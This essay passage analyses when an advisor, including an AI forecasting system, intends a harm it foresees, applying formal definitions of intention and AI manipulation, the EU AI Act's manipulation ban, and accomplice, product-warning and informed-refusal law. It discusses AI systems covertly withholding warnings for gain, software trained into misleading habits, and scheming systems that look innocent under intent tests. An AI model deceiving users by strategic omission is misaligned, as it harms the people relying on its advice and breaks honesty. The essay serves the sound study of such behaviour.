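*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) summarises Ashton's most basic definition of intent. By this definition, an AI system intends a result if it had alternatives, foresees that its action will cause the result, can observe whether the result occurs, and benefits from it.

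The advisor who held back the warning so that the shop would run short meets all four conditions. So does the advisor who has the same share in the rival but gives everybody the bare figure, because none of the conditions concerns why anyone chose their words. That advisor would have said the same with nothing to gain. On this version, an honest forecaster whose pension fund holds stock in a rival supermarket counts as intending every client's shortage that they foresee and could have prevented with another sentence.

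In Ashton's own text, the fourth condition is an aim, though Carroll and colleagues paraphrase it as a benefit. An explicit aim means that the system desires the result or acts in order to cause it. An implicit aim requires only that the system had an alternative it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Ashton includes implicit aims because courts reason this way. For example, someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny aiming to hurt them.

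In the shop example, Ashton's wording is broader than the paraphrase. The advisor who knew the owner's habit and had no share in the rival could have added the warning, and expected it to make a shortage less likely. Under this wording, that makes the shortage an implicit aim, so the advisor intended it despite gaining nothing. Even an advisor who gave the warning would have intended the shortage if a second phone call would have made it slightly less likely. Ashton recognises a version of this problem, noting that a self-driving car that always chose the option least likely to cause harm might never leave the garage.

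The advisor might object that saying "60" did not cause the shortage. Compared with silence, it halved the shortage, but compared with the fuller message, it left the shop ten units short. Ashton's definition requires an account of causation but does not specify one. Ashton also sets aside the legal rule that another person's free decision can break the causal chain, because the rule is hard to express in a causal model. The shop owner's order is such a decision, so the definition leaves the advisor's best defence undecided.

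Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects. Somebody who blows up a plane for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb goes off. By this standard, an advisor who means only to deliver a forecast could obliquely intend the shortage, if the owner does average every number. The advisor's prediction of the owner's response would have to be very reliable. At the supermarket chain where staff cut fewer than a quarter of the proposed orders, nobody could have been almost certain that they would cut a particular one.

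### If the shop would run short anyway

A different approach is to look for the reason behind a choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action made no difference to it. They assume that people choose whatever they expect to turn out best by their own standards. One then picks an alternative action, imagines that it would have led to the same outcome, and checks whether it becomes at least as attractive as what the person did:

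value of the actual choice ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome held fixed

If so, that outcome was the reason for the choice. A further condition keeps only the smallest set of outcomes that passes the check, to exclude irrelevant side effects.

Suppose the advisor earns £100 for giving a forecast and £2 for each sale that goes to the rival, and that the warning would certainly work and take no effort.

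| What the advisor says | Order | Fee | From the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | £0 | £40 | £40 |
| "60" | 50 | £100 | £20 | £120 |
| "60", with the warning about averaging | 60 | £100 | £0 | £100 |

An advisor who cares only about money says "60" and earns £120. If the shop would have run ten units short even with the warning, giving the warning would also have earned £120, so the advisor would have had no reason to leave it out. The advisor therefore left out the warning to cause the shortage.

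Comparing "60" with silence gives a different result. With the shortage held at ten units, the advisor would earn only £20 by staying silent, so the shortage doesn't explain why the advisor spoke. With the fee held at £100, the advisor would earn £140 by staying silent, so the fee does explain it. An investigator who made only this comparison would conclude that the advisor was simply doing a job.

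Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that what someone intended depends on which alternatives their action is compared with, and suggest sometimes including the morally best option. In their example, a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save only George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves George. If his choice is compared with doing nothing, he intended only to save George. Comparing it with saving Tom and Jim shows that he also intended to protect his shoes. For the same reason, the alternatives in the shop have to include the more effective honest message.

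The last step in their definition is less convincing. It treats the intended result as whichever one the person would like best among those they thought possible. Suppose that one call in twenty fails, and that when this happens the owner hears nothing and orders 40. The advisor would prefer this to an order of 50, provided the fee is still paid. The advisor would then count as intending the order of 40, which no message could have influenced, and not the order of 50 that the message was meant to produce.

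Ward and colleagues fix this by asking about each situation separately. In their version, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Under this definition, the advisor intends the order of 50 when the call goes through, but not the order of 40 when the call fails, because that order would have happened whatever the advisor said.

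The table shows how the four advisors fare.

| Did the advisor intend the shortage? | Didn't know the habit | Knew it, no share | Has a share, gives everybody the bare figure | Held back the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ashton's own wording | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner; Ward and colleagues | No | No | No, if the money played no part | Yes |

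The counterfactual test therefore fixes most of the problem, but the qualification about money matters. A fifth advisor might want the rival's money and also be willing to pay £5 to avoid the chore of writing the warning. Either reason would be enough to leave the warning out. If the shop were certain to run short, this advisor would still say only "60" to avoid the chore, so under a simple version of the test the advisor did not intend the shortage. Under the full definitions, the advisor intended both to save effort and to cause the shortage, because the fuller message becomes equally attractive only if the shortage is certain and the chore is also removed.

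Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and would have planted it to kill either one alone. It would be absurd to conclude that he intended neither death just because neither was necessary to his decision. An advisor's defence that "I would have said the same with nothing to gain" is therefore incomplete, because the money might still have been one of the advisor's reasons even if it wasn't necessary. Offering to write the warning for the advisor would help show whether it was, since an advisor who only wanted to avoid the chore would accept.

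Ward and colleagues also prove that agents cannot intentionally cause outcomes they believe they can't influence. If the owner would order 40 whatever anyone said, the advisor didn't intentionally cause that order, even if the advisor wanted it. But this applies only if nothing the advisor could have said would have changed the order. If hearing about last year's missed sales would have changed the owner's mind, an advisor who knew this and withheld the information could have intended the advice to fail, even though the owner completely ignored it.

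### What the test misses

The counterfactual test doesn't count an advisor who merely doesn't care about an outcome as intending it. Yet Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car, and most people would blame him whether or not he intended it. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), which builds on Ashton's work, warns that a narrow definition of intention can label unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects. It proposes adding oblique intent to the counterfactual accounts, which would then cover advisors who foresaw a near-certain shortage and left out a sentence to be brief.

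Applying the test to a real system is also difficult, because its preferences are hidden. Ward and colleagues suggest making the outcome certain and watching whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that this gives the same answers as their original definition if the system always does what is best for its goals, and if it departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. Without the second assumption, a scheming advisor might look innocent. Once the shop is certain to run short, the advisor has no reason either to hide the warning or to give it, so it might go on saying "60".

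Ward and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the test, this is evidence that the model intended its first answer to make the user seek help.

Another trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused once the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped when the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the substance, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly,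 an AI advisor told that "the shop will run short whatever you say" might start to discuss shortages because the user had just mentioned one. That change would not show why it had left out the warning before.

Analysing many cases can reduce such errors. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes calculating how strongly a recorded event points to an intention. If the result is unclear, the method generates and analyses similar scenarios until there is enough evidence or it reaches a set limit. With an AI advisor, the scenarios could vary the owner's habits or who owns the rival.

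Adding more cases doesn't help with habits that a system picked up in training. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program instead, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. By the test, the program didn't intend to get the coin, although it had learned to run to the end only because the coin was there.

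Forecasting software could develop in the same way. If training rewarded it for the rival's sales, it might learn to give competing shops short answers, and keep doing so after the reward was removed. Under the test, the software would then have no intention to cause shortages, even though the shortages explain why it learned the habit. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adopts Ward and colleagues' definition, instead bases intention on the design, and counts an outcome as intentional if a developer structured an algorithm to cause it. This covers a company that deliberately trained its software to give misleadingly short answers, but not one that rewarded profit without asking how the software produced it.

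### Manipulation with or without intent

Current definitions of manipulation by AI systems build on earlier work, such as a 2021 proposal by Kenton and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They proposed that a language system manipulates someone if the person responds to what it communicates in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of three reasons: the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the system pressured the person by attaching a penalty to refusing. The definition does not require intent. Kenton and colleagues require a benefit to separate manipulation from random error, and think that developers can often identify this benefit from the goal they trained the system to pursue.

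This has the same weakness as foresight plus benefit, and doesn't even require foresight. The two advisors with a share in the rival gave the same number to the same owner and earned the same £20, so under it either both manipulated the owner or neither did. It is also unclear whether they benefited, because they earned £20 more than if the owner had ordered 60, but £20 less from the rival than if they had kept quiet.

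If the order of 50 does count as a benefit, discounted advice is a borderline case, because the verdict depends on what counts as "adopted". The owner now believes that demand is about 50, which is false but closer to the truth than the old belief. The owner already had faith in averaging before the advisor spoke.

Their definition of deception fits this case better. They adapted it from Searcy and Nowicki's work on animal communication. There, an animal deceives another if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would make sense if the signal meant something that is untrue. Searcy and Nowicki exclude withheld signals because most studies of animal signals concern situations where nobody expects cooperation, such as fights or mate choice. Kenton and colleagues include them because they want AI systems to cooperate with people. The shop owner hears "60" and no warning,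 and orders 50. That order would make sense if the lack of a warning meant that averaging was safe this week, which is false. Giving a true number without the warning can therefore be deception, whether or not the advisor meant to deceive.

Carroll and colleagues describe four features on which definitions of manipulation differ (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but don't settle on a single definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward, though it may not act on that incentive. It has intent if it behaves as though it were reasoning or planning towards some objective. Influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues accept that someone can manipulate people with true statements, and give the example of discouraging a traveller from boarding a plane by mentioning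 real, recent crashes.

Both advisors with a share have an incentive to let the shop run short, but only the one who held back the warning planned for the shortage. That plan was also covert, because the owner heard the number but didn't know the advisor was counting on the averaging. An analysis that includes intent therefore separates the two advisors. Carroll and colleagues warn that leaving intent out would count accidents as manipulation, but they concede that there is no agreed way to measure it.

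Discounted advice is a borderline case when judged by harm. Under one proposed definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Without the advisor's message, the owner would have ordered 40 and lost twenty sales instead of ten, so the message did no harm. But if the action is deleting the warning from a finished report, the owner would have been better off without the deletion, so it did cause harm. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in choosing a baseline for recommender systems, since nobody knows exactly what people would have watched or believed without the system.

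Google DeepMind's current definition puts more weight on the method of influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., March 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion instead supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and is open about its goals. Laura Weidinger, a co-author, also worked on the 2021 definition, and both definitions include the idea of a faulty mental state.

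Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always involves process harm, because it undermines the person's reasoning even if it fails. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. An advisor who held back the warning to exploit the owner's averaging arguably caused process harm, but the resulting order of 50 was better for the owner than the one they would have placed if the advisor had said nothing. The word "deliberately" excludes an advisor who gives everybody the bare figure.

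However, a definition can cover manipulation that the measurements based on it miss. Akbulut and colleagues estimate process harm by counting manipulative cues in what a model writes, and the message "60" contains none.

The next table compares how these definitions apply to three owners, assuming that the advisor has a share in the rival and wants the shop to run short.

| Definition | Reversed: order of 35 | Discounted: order of 50 | Ignored: order of 40 | What decides the discounted case |
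|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, manipulation | Inside | On the line | Outside | Whether the owner adopted a faulty belief |
| Kenton and colleagues, deception | Inside | Inside, if the order counts as a benefit | Outside | A withheld signal counts |
| Carroll and colleagues, all four features | Inside | On the line | Outside | Whether to compare the message with silence or with the warning |
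| Akbulut and colleagues | Inside | Probably inside | Outside, unless the advisor hoped to sway the owner | Deliberately exploiting a mental shortcut |

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others.

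The ban in the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and systems intended to change behaviour, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Lawmakers later added manipulative and deceptive techniques and extended the ban to unintended distortion of behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes the European Parliament's text of June 2023, which already contains both changes.

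The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission issued guidelines two days later. The German regulator's page *Prohibited practices* describes them as non-binding and adds that authorities must assess each case individually. The guidelines set four conditions, and the ban applies only to a system that meets all of them. They also require a plausible causal link involving the distorted behaviour, as Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains.

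Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. In early 2026, another part of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced action under Article 5. Two bans since added to the article, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes them as separate points, (ba) and (bb), and neither concerns advice.

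The phrase "or the effect" means no one has to prove that anyone aimed to distort the owner's behaviour, but "purposefully" still applies to the technique. It would be hard to describe software that gives every client a figure without a warning as using a purposefully manipulative technique, whatever happens to the shop. A company that trained its software to drop the warning only for its competitors would have a much weaker defence.

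Even that company could reply that its software didn't impair the owner's ability to make an informed decision, because the owner knew more after hearing "60" than before, and leaving out a sentence didn't reduce that knowledge. The software arguably caused a decision that the owner wouldn't otherwise have taken, but it was the better decision to order 50 instead of 40. This seems to leave discounted advice outside the ban unless the advisor does something more, such as encouraging the owner to average. A system that said "60" to make a distrustful owner order 35 would be closer to violating the ban, because it would make the decision worse.

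Neither system would meet the requirement of significant harm in a single week. According to the Commission's page for *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, such harm includes sufficiently important damage to financial interests, but ten lost sales worth £80 would hardly qualify. Over a year, the same weekly loss would total £4,160, which a small shop might well notice.

Medical advice could meet the harm requirement much more easily. Suppose an AI system correctly tells a patient to take two tablets a day, predicts that the patient will compromise on one, and does not mention that one a day does not work. The harm could be severe, so the case would depend on whether omitting a fact can be a manipulative or deceptive technique, and whether the omission impairs a decision that the patient was already likely to get wrong.

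## When does the law hold an advisor liable for a failure they foresaw?

No special legal rule covers people who give sound advice but expect the listener to ignore it. The closest criminal rules cover people who sell something useful, knowing that the buyer will use it to commit a crime. In writing these rules, judges and legislators had to decide whether knowing that the buyer will commit a crime is as bad as wanting the buyer to commit it.

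### Knowing what the customer will do

Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in California in the 1960s. Police investigating prostitution found three women using it to take calls from clients. Lauria admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes and told the police, "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them." Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, arguing that someone who keeps providing a service while knowing what customers use it for must intend to help them.

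Fleming's opinion in *People v. Lauria* (1967) rejected this argument, at least for minor offences, holding that a supplier must intend to further the crime as well as know about it. A court can infer that intention from knowledge if the supplier has a "stake in the venture", as with a man who knowingly rented a room to a prostitute at a grossly inflated price. It can also do so if the goods have no honest use, such as marked cards, or if the quantity is suspicious, as when a drug wholesaler sold a small-town doctor more than 300 times the morphine he would normally need. If the crime is serious enough, knowledge alone may suffice. Fleming thought that someone who sells petrol knowing that the buyer will make firebombs could be taken to intend the result. The case against Lauria failed because he charged prostitutes the normal price for an ordinary service, and prostitution was only a misdemeanour.

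Lauria earned the same from a prostitute as from a nurse who worked odd hours. The advisor with a share in the rival shop, by contrast, earns £20 if the owner averages and nothing extra if the owner orders 60. By Fleming's reasoning, a court could infer from the share that an advisor who knew the owner's habit intended the shortage. That inference would be wrong about the advisor who gives everybody the bare figure, but Fleming wrote only that courts *may* infer intention this way. An advisor who could show that other clients also got just the number would have a good argument against the inference.

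The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state criminal laws, is stricter about intention. It treats someone as an accomplice only if they help "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the crime. Summers explains that helping the crime must be the accomplice's conscious object. The Institute considered but dropped a wider clause covering people who knowingly gave substantial help. The Marshall Islands has such a clause, which UNODC's *Section 2.06* reproduces alongside the purpose rule.

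New York has a separate offence for people who knowingly help with a crime, and usually punishes them less severely than those who want the crime to happen. Under the New York State Senate's *Criminal facilitation in the fourth degree*, a person commits a misdemeanour by providing the means or opportunity for a crime while "believing it probable" that they are aiding someone who intends to commit one. The help must actually contribute to a felony, and the offence is more serious if that felony is one of the gravest.

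England's *Serious Crime Act 2007* has separate offences for intent and belief. Section 44 covers people who intend to encourage or assist a crime, but someone doesn't count as intending this merely because it was a foreseeable consequence of their act. Section 45 covers people who believe that the crime will be committed and that their act will encourage or assist it. Neither offence requires the crime to take place, and either can carry the same maximum sentence as the crime itself, so England, unlike New York, doesn't treat belief as automatically less serious than purpose. Defendants aren't guilty if they prove that they acted reasonably, which courts judge partly by the seriousness of the expected crime and the defendant's claimed purpose.

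A locksmith who sells tools to a known burglar, hoping the burglar will quit, could be guilty in New York or England but wouldn't be an accomplice under the Model Penal Code. If the same rules applied to advice, the advisor who knew the owner's habit and had no share would be treated the same way.

### Services with millions of customers

The US Supreme Court has recently taken a narrow view of what counts as knowingly helping a wrongdoer in two lawsuits over online services. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They relied on a law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The companies knew that ISIS supporters used their platforms, and their algorithms recommended ISIS videos to some users.

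The court unanimously rejected the claim because liability required conscious and culpable participation in the attack itself, and the companies had treated ISIS like any other user. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the court was "leery" of making companies liable for "mere passive nonfeasance", or failure to act. It would have required much stronger evidence of help and guilty knowledge to treat the failure to remove ISIS as participation.

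The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al.*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music businesses sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to copy music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for copying. In the same period, it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

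Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that Cox wasn't liable. A company is liable for its customers' copying only if it intended them to use its service for that. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the company encouraged copying or tailored the service to it. Cox had done neither, and knowing about its customers' copying without doing enough to stop it did not make Cox liable.

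Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule was too narrow. She wrote that it would let a company safely sell a connection to someone who says their last provider cut them off for piracy. She would have applied the ordinary law on aiding and abetting, which also requires intention but allows courts to infer it from knowledge. She quoted the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, under which someone who acts knowing that a result is "certain, or substantially certain" is treated as if they had wanted it. For example, a court could find that a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone, intentionally aided the shooting.

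Cox wasn't liable even under this rule, because it knew which connections people had used but not which member of a household or student in a dormitory was responsible. Sotomayor compared this with *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), in which gun makers knew that some dealers sold to drug cartels, but Mexico hadn't shown that the makers knew which dealers did.

An advisor with one client, by contrast, knows who will place the order, how that person treats advice and how many units the shop will lack. If the owner's averaging is as reliable as the example assumes, Sotomayor's approach would let a court treat the advisor as having intended the shortage, even if the advisor had no share in the rival. Under the majority's approach, the same advisor would be liable only if they had encouraged the owner to average or had designed the advice to cause a shortage.

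A company whose software advises millions of people could more easily claim to be like Cox, because it knows that many of them will discount the advice but may not know which ones. That claim would be weaker if the software recorded how each user responded. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the decision will make it harder to sue AI companies over copyright infringement by their users. But the ruling concerns copyright and doesn't decide what such a company owes the people it advises.

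### How certain does the foresight have to be?

English courts have dealt with the difference between foreseeing a result and intending it mainly in murder cases. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit a hard surface and died. Murder requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could find this intention if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this was too broad and replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. If a defendant wasn't trying to kill or seriously injure anyone, the jury may find that he intended to only if death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from his actions and he knew this.

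Even when a defendant knew that a result was virtually certain, English judges have generally told juries that they may find intention, not that they must. This leaves juries some room to find no intention when the defendant had an unusual reason for acting, as with a father who throws his child from a burning building to save him.

*Woollin* concerned the results of the defendant's own act. The leading case on results that depend on someone else's choice is the UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016). Ameen Jogee stood at the door of a house and egged on his friend Mohammed Hirsi, who stabbed a man to death. Under a rule dating from 1985, Jogee was guilty of murder if he had joined in a crime and foreseen that Hirsi might go on to stab someone with the intention required for murder. The Supreme Court held that this rule was a mistake. According to its press summary, foresight is "simply evidence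 (albeit sometimes strong evidence)" that someone intended to assist or encourage. The court set aside Jogee's murder conviction, and a second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

For about thirty years, English courts could convict someone of murder because they had foreseen what a companion might do. The old rule had some sense to it, since people who join in violence with an armed friend risk other people's lives. But it meant that someone who only thought his friend might intend serious harm could be convicted of murder, even though the friend had to actually intend it.

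In the shop example, a jury applying *Jogee* could treat the advisor's foresight of the shortage as evidence, along with the share in the rival, a warning that the advisor wrote and then deleted, and what the advisor told other clients. Under *Woollin*, foresight would count for much less unless the owner was extremely predictable, because an advisor who had read the research on advice would expect the owner to discount the recommendation somewhat but couldn't be virtually certain that the owner would order 50.

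### Why these rules fit the shop badly

All these rules require a crime, or at least a wrong done to someone else. Ordering too few units isn't a crime and mainly harms the owner's own business, so the advisor has no wrongdoer to assist. The advice is also a poor example of assistance, since it made the shortage worse only for the owner who reversed it.

Parliament has made exceptions for suicide and self-harm. Suicide isn't a crime in England, but intentionally encouraging or assisting it is a crime under the Suicide Act 1961. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to intentionally encourage or assist serious self-harm. The Serious Crime Act 2007 leaves both to these separate offences. No similar offence covers encouraging someone to run their business badly.

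The reasons for being lenient with suppliers also don't apply well to advisors. Courts worry that shopkeepers and phone companies would otherwise have to investigate their customers. Fleming warned about "amateur law enforcement" and the disruption it would bring to everyday life. But an advisor can tell a client that averaging will empty the shelf without policing anyone. The client benefits from the warning and may well have paid for it.

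### Warnings that people will ignore

The law on dangerous products is closer to the advisor's problem, because manufacturers often know that people will ignore their warnings and hurt themselves. American courts used to be fairly lenient with manufacturers who gave a warning. Comment j to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) allowed a seller to assume that customers would read and follow a warning, and it did not treat a product as defective if following the warning made it safe to use.

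The American Law Institute abandoned that position in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Under comment l to section 2, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a danger by changing the design generally has to do so, and can't rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. The comment's reasons are that warnings may not reach the people who use the product, and that users may be inattentive or have too little motivation to follow them. If no safer design is reasonably available, an adequate warning is normally enough.

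The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a wheel half an inch too large for it when the tyre exploded and injured him. A label on the tyre warned against this, with a picture of a worker being thrown into the air. It also told mechanics never to lean over a tyre while inflating it, which Martinez had done. He argued that a different design for the wire at the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion, and that competitors already used it. He did not claim that the warning was inadequate.

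The court upheld the finding that the tyre was defective. The dissenting judges objected that Martinez had ignored a clear warning and that the tyre was safe for anyone who followed it. An advisor who says "60" and blames the owner for ordering 50 is making essentially the same defence. The majority answered that a clear warning is one factor in judging whether a product is reasonably safe, but doesn't automatically excuse a manufacturer that could have used a safer design.

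Goodrich could strengthen a tyre without taking any decision away from Martinez, who had no wish to work with a weaker one. An advisor who secretly arranged for the supplier to deliver 60 units would be overruling the owner, so the comparison doesn't show that the shop advisor must also find a way to prevent the shortage. It works better when the advisor also controls how the owner places the order. For example, software that recommends a figure could show the expected number of lost sales whenever someone changes it. That design would be safer and would still let the owner order 50.

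### Proving that the listener would have listened

If the advisor should have given the warning and didn't, the owner must usually still show that it would have made a difference. This is hard to prove because it depends on what someone would have done if they had heard the warning.

In many American states, if a manufacturer failed to warn, the court presumes that an injured customer would have followed an adequate warning unless the manufacturer produces evidence to the contrary. Lawyers call this the heeding presumption. In *Technical Chemical Co. v. Jacobs* (1972), the Texas Supreme Court derived it from comment j, which lets a manufacturer who gives a warning assume that people will follow it. The court reasoned that a customer who received no warning should have the benefit of the same assumption. The presumption is generous, given how often people ignore warnings, and some states reject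 it. The main argument for it is that the manufacturer, by not warning, created the uncertainty about what the customer would have done.

In the British case *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol & Co* (1962), a widow lost her claim because of evidence that her husband wouldn't have worn a safety belt if he'd had one. He was a steel erector who fell about 70 feet to his death from a tower in a Scottish shipyard. His employers should have provided a belt, but they had moved the belts to another site a few days earlier. Witnesses said he had hardly ever worn one when they were available, and the House of Lords accepted that he wouldn't have worn one that day. The employers' breach of duty therefore hadn't caused his death. The judges also held that the employers had no duty to urge such an experienced man to wear a belt.

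The expectation that people will ignore a warning can therefore hurt a defendant or help one. A manufacturer who expects this while designing a tyre may have to do more than print a label, but after an accident an employer may owe nothing, even for a clear breach of duty, if it can prove that a warning would have been ignored. The moral argument that an advisor can be responsible for leaving out a futile warning doesn't support a claim for compensation, because compensation is meant to make good a loss that the breach caused.

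The advisor would have trouble proving as much as McWilliams's employers did. McWilliams had been offered belts for years and had not worn them, but the shop owner has only ever discounted numbers that came without an explanation. That shows little about how the owner would respond to a sentence explaining what the discount does. The comparison would be much fairer if the advisor had explained averaging in March, April and May, and the owner had still averaged each time.

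English courts usually decide what a client would have done by asking what was more likely than not, an approach the Court of Appeal set out in *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995). In the shop example, suppose the ten missed sales cost the owner £80. If there was a 60% chance that the owner would have heeded the warning and ordered 60, the owner can recover the full £80, less a deduction if the owner was also careless. If the chance was 30%, the owner recovers nothing, even though leaving out the warning lost three sales on average. An advisor who leaves out the same warning for a hundred owners, each with a 30% chance of listening, would cause about 300 lost sales and might not have to pay for any of them.

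### Telling people what refusal will cost

Doctors can't redesign their patients and must respect a refusal, so the law on medical advice is closer to the shop's situation than the law on tyres is. The most relevant case is *Truman v. Thomas*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1980. Dr Claude Thomas was Rena Truman's family doctor for several years in the 1960s. He advised her to have a smear test, which can detect cervical cancer early, but she never had one. She died of cervical cancer in 1970, aged 30. There was evidence that a test while Thomas was her doctor would probably have found the cancer in time to save her.

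Thomas had correctly advised Truman to have the test, and she had declined. But he had never told her what could happen if she went without it. He argued that she had made her own choice, and a jury found in his favour. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the trial judge hadn't told the jury about a doctor's duty to disclose.

California doctors already had to explain the significant risks of a treatment before a patient agreed to it. The court reasoned that a patient who refuses needs information just as much, because refusing is also a decision about her own body. Under this rule, which lawyers call informed refusal, if a patient indicates that she will decline a test, her doctor has to tell her about the risks that a reasonable person would want to know before refusing.

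The dissenting judges objected that doctors would have to spend much of their time lecturing patients on everything they might decline. They also thought that most adults already knew why doctors recommended the test. These are reasonable concerns, and the majority limited the duty to significant information and excluded generally known dangers, so a doctor needn't tell a smoker that smoking is bad for them. But a patient who is told only that she should have a smear test can't tell from that whether declining it risks an inconvenience or her life.

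Thomas, like an advisor who says only "60", didn't explain what would happen if his advice was ignored. If the owner says, "I'll go for 50, then," the reasoning in *Truman* suggests that the advisor should explain what will happen. It is less clear what the advisor owes an owner who hangs up without saying anything, because Thomas knew that Truman was refusing, whereas the advisor only predicts the order. Still, an advisor confident enough to profit from the prediction can hardly claim it was too uncertain to mention.

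To win, Truman's children also had to show that a reasonable person in her position would have had the test if the doctor had explained the risk. This standard means courts don't have to guess about one woman's character, but it could deny compensation to someone who would have listened for unusual reasons. It also helps a stubborn shop owner, because a reasonable owner who understood the averaging problem and trusted the figure would probably order 60.

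*Truman* imposes a duty to inform. Thomas didn't have to persuade Truman, and she could still have refused once she understood the risk. An advisor who explains the shortage has done what this kind of law requires, even if the owner still chooses 50.

The decision relied on the trust between doctors and patients, and how much less patients know. A court wouldn't necessarily apply it to someone who forecasts sales for businesses. A British business that buys advice can normally expect reasonable care and skill under the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, but what this requires depends on what the business asked for. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that an advisor's liability depends on the purpose of the advice, meaning the risk the advisor was supposed to guard against. So the moral difference between hiring an advisor to help set the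 order and buying only a forecast is likely to matter in court too.

### Advisors who owe loyalty

An advisor can be liable for carelessness without having a personal stake in the outcome, so one who omits an important warning because they are busy can owe as much in damages as one who omits it for money. Courts deal with personal stakes mainly through the rules for fiduciaries, people such as lawyers, trustees and agents who have undertaken to act in someone else's interests. A fiduciary must not let their own interests conflict with their duty, or profit from their position, unless the client knows the relevant facts and agrees.

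In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the US Supreme Court considered an investment adviser that bought shares shortly before recommending them to its subscribers, then sold at a profit after the recommendations pushed the price up. It did this six times without telling anyone. The court held that the regulator could stop the practice without proving that the adviser meant to harm its clients or that they had lost money, even if the advice was sound. The clients were entitled to know about the adviser's interest, which could influence the advice "consciously or unconsciously", so that they could judge how much to trust it.

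Those clients' adviser profited when they followed its advice, whereas the shop owner's advisor profits when the owner doesn't follow it fully. But in both cases the client doesn't know that the advisor has a reason to prefer one message over another. An owner who knew about the share might have asked why the advisor said so little.

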